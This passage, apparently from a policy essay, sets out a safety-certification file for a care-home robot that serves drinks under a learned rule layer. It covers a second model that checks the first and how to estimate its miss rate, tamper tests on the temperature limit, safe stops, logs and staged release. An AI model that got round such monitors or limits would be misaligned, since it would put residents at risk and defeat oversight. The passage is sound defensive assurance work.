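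The argument for independence follows the precedent of two-channel emergency stops. To pass the test, the temperature limit must hold when the assessor makes the planning model command the robot to pick up a scalding cup, when the assessor disconnects the model's computer, and when the assessor tries to change the limit from inside the model.

To test a second model that checks the first, the assessor collects 30 unsafe handovers that the first model approved and gives them to the second. If the second catches 27, it seems to reduce misses by a factor of ten. With so few cases, however, its true miss rate could be as high as 24%, so a cautious assessor would credit it with a reduction of about a factor of four. ISO 13849-1 has a points system for common-cause failures in hardware, but there is no agreed equivalent for models that share a camera, training text or constitution.

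### Stopping and changing the robot

The file must define what the robot does when it refuses or breaks down. The Machinery Regulation requires that nothing a machine is holding can fall, that nothing can block a stop command, and that a lost wireless connection cannot cause danger. Having the robot carry a cup of tea is a good way to test all three requirements.

The assessor could divide the handover into five stages, from picking up the cup to the moment the resident takes its weight. At each stage, the robot faces a refusal by the rule layer, a certified stop, a power cut, a lost network connection and a covered camera. Three attempts at each combination make 75 trials. The robot passes if it never drops or spills the drink and restarts only when a trained staff member tells it to. For a humanoid, the assessor would still lack a published standard on how to stop without falling.

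Change control has precedents in medicine. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, makers of medical devices in the EU submit planned changes to a notified body, which checks whether the changed device would still meet the law. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* contrasts this with the AI Act, which does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one.

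To test the care home's procedure, the assessor changes three things without warning: one word of the constitution, the model version and the type of cup. The robot should not start after the first two changes. Staff should catch the third, because no checksum covers the cups. Model developers have not yet publicly committed to announcing every change and keeping old versions available. The Commission also does not have to carry the AI Act's article on planned changes over into the machinery rules.

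### Logs and incident reports

The Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on safety-related decisions made by their software-based safety systems. The maker must keep the data for a year. If "self-evolving" is read narrowly, a maker with a fixed model would not have this duty, although investigators would need its records just as much.

The robot makes 58,400 handovers a year. If each record is 10 megabytes, including a short video, a year's records total about 600 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Privacy is a harder problem than storage, because the videos show frail people in their home. The care home could keep routine records on its own equipment for a short time and save longer extracts only after an incident, but it would be less able to do this where the law requires it to keep records for a year.

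For the acceptance test, staff stage ten incidents with cool water and do not tell the maker what happened. Within one working day, the maker must work out from the log what the camera recorded, which rules and model were in use, what the robot decided and what it did next. If any incident remains unexplained, the log needs more detail.

Reporting rules already exist in other fields. The AI Act generally gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident, and US regulators have required reports of certain crashes involving automated cars since 2021. Reports on the care-home robot should include unsafe handovers that hurt nobody.

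The European data are weak here. The European Commission wanted to include accidents outside the workplace in its study of machinery injuries, but the format of the European Injury Database was incompatible, so the study concentrates on workers. If a resident and a care assistant were burned in the same accident, the care assistant would be more likely to appear in the figures.

### The assessor and the release

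IEC 61508 and the EU's notified bodies provide precedents for an independent assessor. It is harder to establish whether the assessor can judge a learned rule layer. Another team could test this by hiding ten known faults in the file, such as a hazard without a test or a trial counted twice. An assessor who finds eight of them has probably also found most of the real faults that are equally easy to detect.

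Assessors do not yet have an agreed method for this work. A proposal to UN vehicle regulators, published as GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, warns that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how carmakers develop safety functions with AI. The group working on the problem has been given an extra year, and GlobalAutoRegs lists June 2027 as the date for submitting the group's formal document. In April 2025, Europe's notified bodies for machinery had a working group on AI safety features but had not decided which of their specialist groups would take on the subject. Research offers assessors limited help. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to standards.

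Even a good assessor will miss some hazards, so the file ends with a plan for a staged release. California issued separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a driver, testing them without one and offering them to the public. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and the state suspended the company's driverless permits. It could do so quickly because it had kept control of each stage.

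The care-home robot could have three stages of 25 days each. Suppose there is a hazard nobody has listed, which arises on average once in 1,000 days of operation by one robot:

| Stage | Homes, with one robot each | Drinks and supervision | Chance that the hazard arises during the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Cool water, with a care assistant beside the robot | 2.5% |
| 2 | 10 | Lukewarm drinks, with an assistant in the room | 22% |
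| 3 | 100 | Warm drinks below the certified limit, with an assistant on call | 92% |

One home would take nearly seven years to give the same chance of revealing a rare fault as the third stage. The first stage is therefore useful for finding common faults but reveals little about rare ones. To pass a stage, the robot must injure nobody and stay within the miss rate claimed in its file. If an incident has a cause not listed in the hazard log, the robots return to the previous stage while the maker investigates.

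The Machinery Regulation has no such stages. Once a robot has its CE marking, the regulation doesn't limit how many the maker can sell. It exempts research machines built for temporary use in laboratories, but this doesn't cover a care home. The maker would therefore probably need the marking before the first trial with residents, even though the trial is meant to supply some of the evidence.

### What each view would accept

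All three views could accept the hazard log, the safe states, the logs and incident reports, the independent assessor and the staged release. They would probably disagree about the other five parts:

| Part of the file | Traditional functional-safety engineers | Google DeepMind's robotics researchers | Supporters of safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of use | Accept | Accept for an early product, but want a wider range of tasks later | Accept, and the argument depends on them |
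| Risk reduction claimed for the rule layer | Reject any figure above zero | Accept, though their published constitutions come with no safety guarantee | Accept a small factor for a narrow rule |
| Test results | Accept as a measure of quality, but not as grounds for credit | Accept, and would add wider benchmarks | Accept if the trials match the lounge |
| Independence | Accept for the temperature limit, but not for a second model | Accept a second model on separate hardware | Accept a second model if measurements show how many misses it shares |
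| Change control | Accept, with a new assessment for each model | Accept for the main rules, but want people on site to be able to amend the text | Accept a plan with tests agreed in advance |

The disagreement about credit matters less for this robot because the file requires serious hazards to remain acceptable without the rule layer. A traditional engineer could replace the factor of three with one and still approve the tea round, but would have to decide whether 44 warm spills a year were tolerable. A robot that relied only on a learned rule to serve peanut biscuits safely would fail the file's test, even if supporters of constitutions thought the rule worked well.

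### Cost, delay and false assurance

Intertek (2025) warns that outside assessment adds cost, time and complexity, and makers must also prove how an adaptive machine behaves, which is difficult. Small companies would find this hardest. According to the European Union, small and medium-sized companies make up about 98% of the machinery sector. If a file costs €300,000, an illustrative figure, it adds €15,000 per robot for a maker that sells 20 robots and €150 per robot for one that sells 2,000.

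Robot makers can share some of the cost. A company could sell a rule layer that a notified body has already assessed, and a robot maker could then use it without needing another third-party assessment just for including it. The trials with individual residents can't be shared, but they take fairly little time. Thirty trials with each of three people, at five minutes a trial, take a nurse seven and a half hours. A regulator could also ask for a much shorter file when the rule layer isn't credited with reducing risk and the worst likely result is a spill of lukewarm liquid.

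Delay can cause harm too. Suppose a new model would reduce unsafe handovers from 22 to 11 a year in each home. If it had to repeat all three stages, the 75-day wait would lead to about two extra unsafe handovers per home. But the maker can't be sure of the improvement before testing the model, and it could do worse with one particular resident. A good compromise would be to run both models until the trials are finished and let either one block a handover. The robot would refuse to hand over more drinks during that time, so this would only work if the staff had time to serve them.

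A thick file can also lead people to trust a robot more than they should. A care assistant who sees a certificate on the wall may stop watching the handovers, and the Nimrod's owners had a safety case before the aircraft crashed. Adding pages would not prevent this. The acceptance tests help because they give an outsider repeated chances to prove the file wrong, but they work only if the regulator is willing to reject robots that fail.

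Describing the robot as "certified safe" would be misleading. A better notice in the lounge would state that the certified controls limit the drink's temperature and stop the arm, that the robot may still offer a cup to someone who cannot hold it, and that the approval ends if the supplier changes the model without repeating the tests. Staff could act on this during the tea round without reading the rest of the file.
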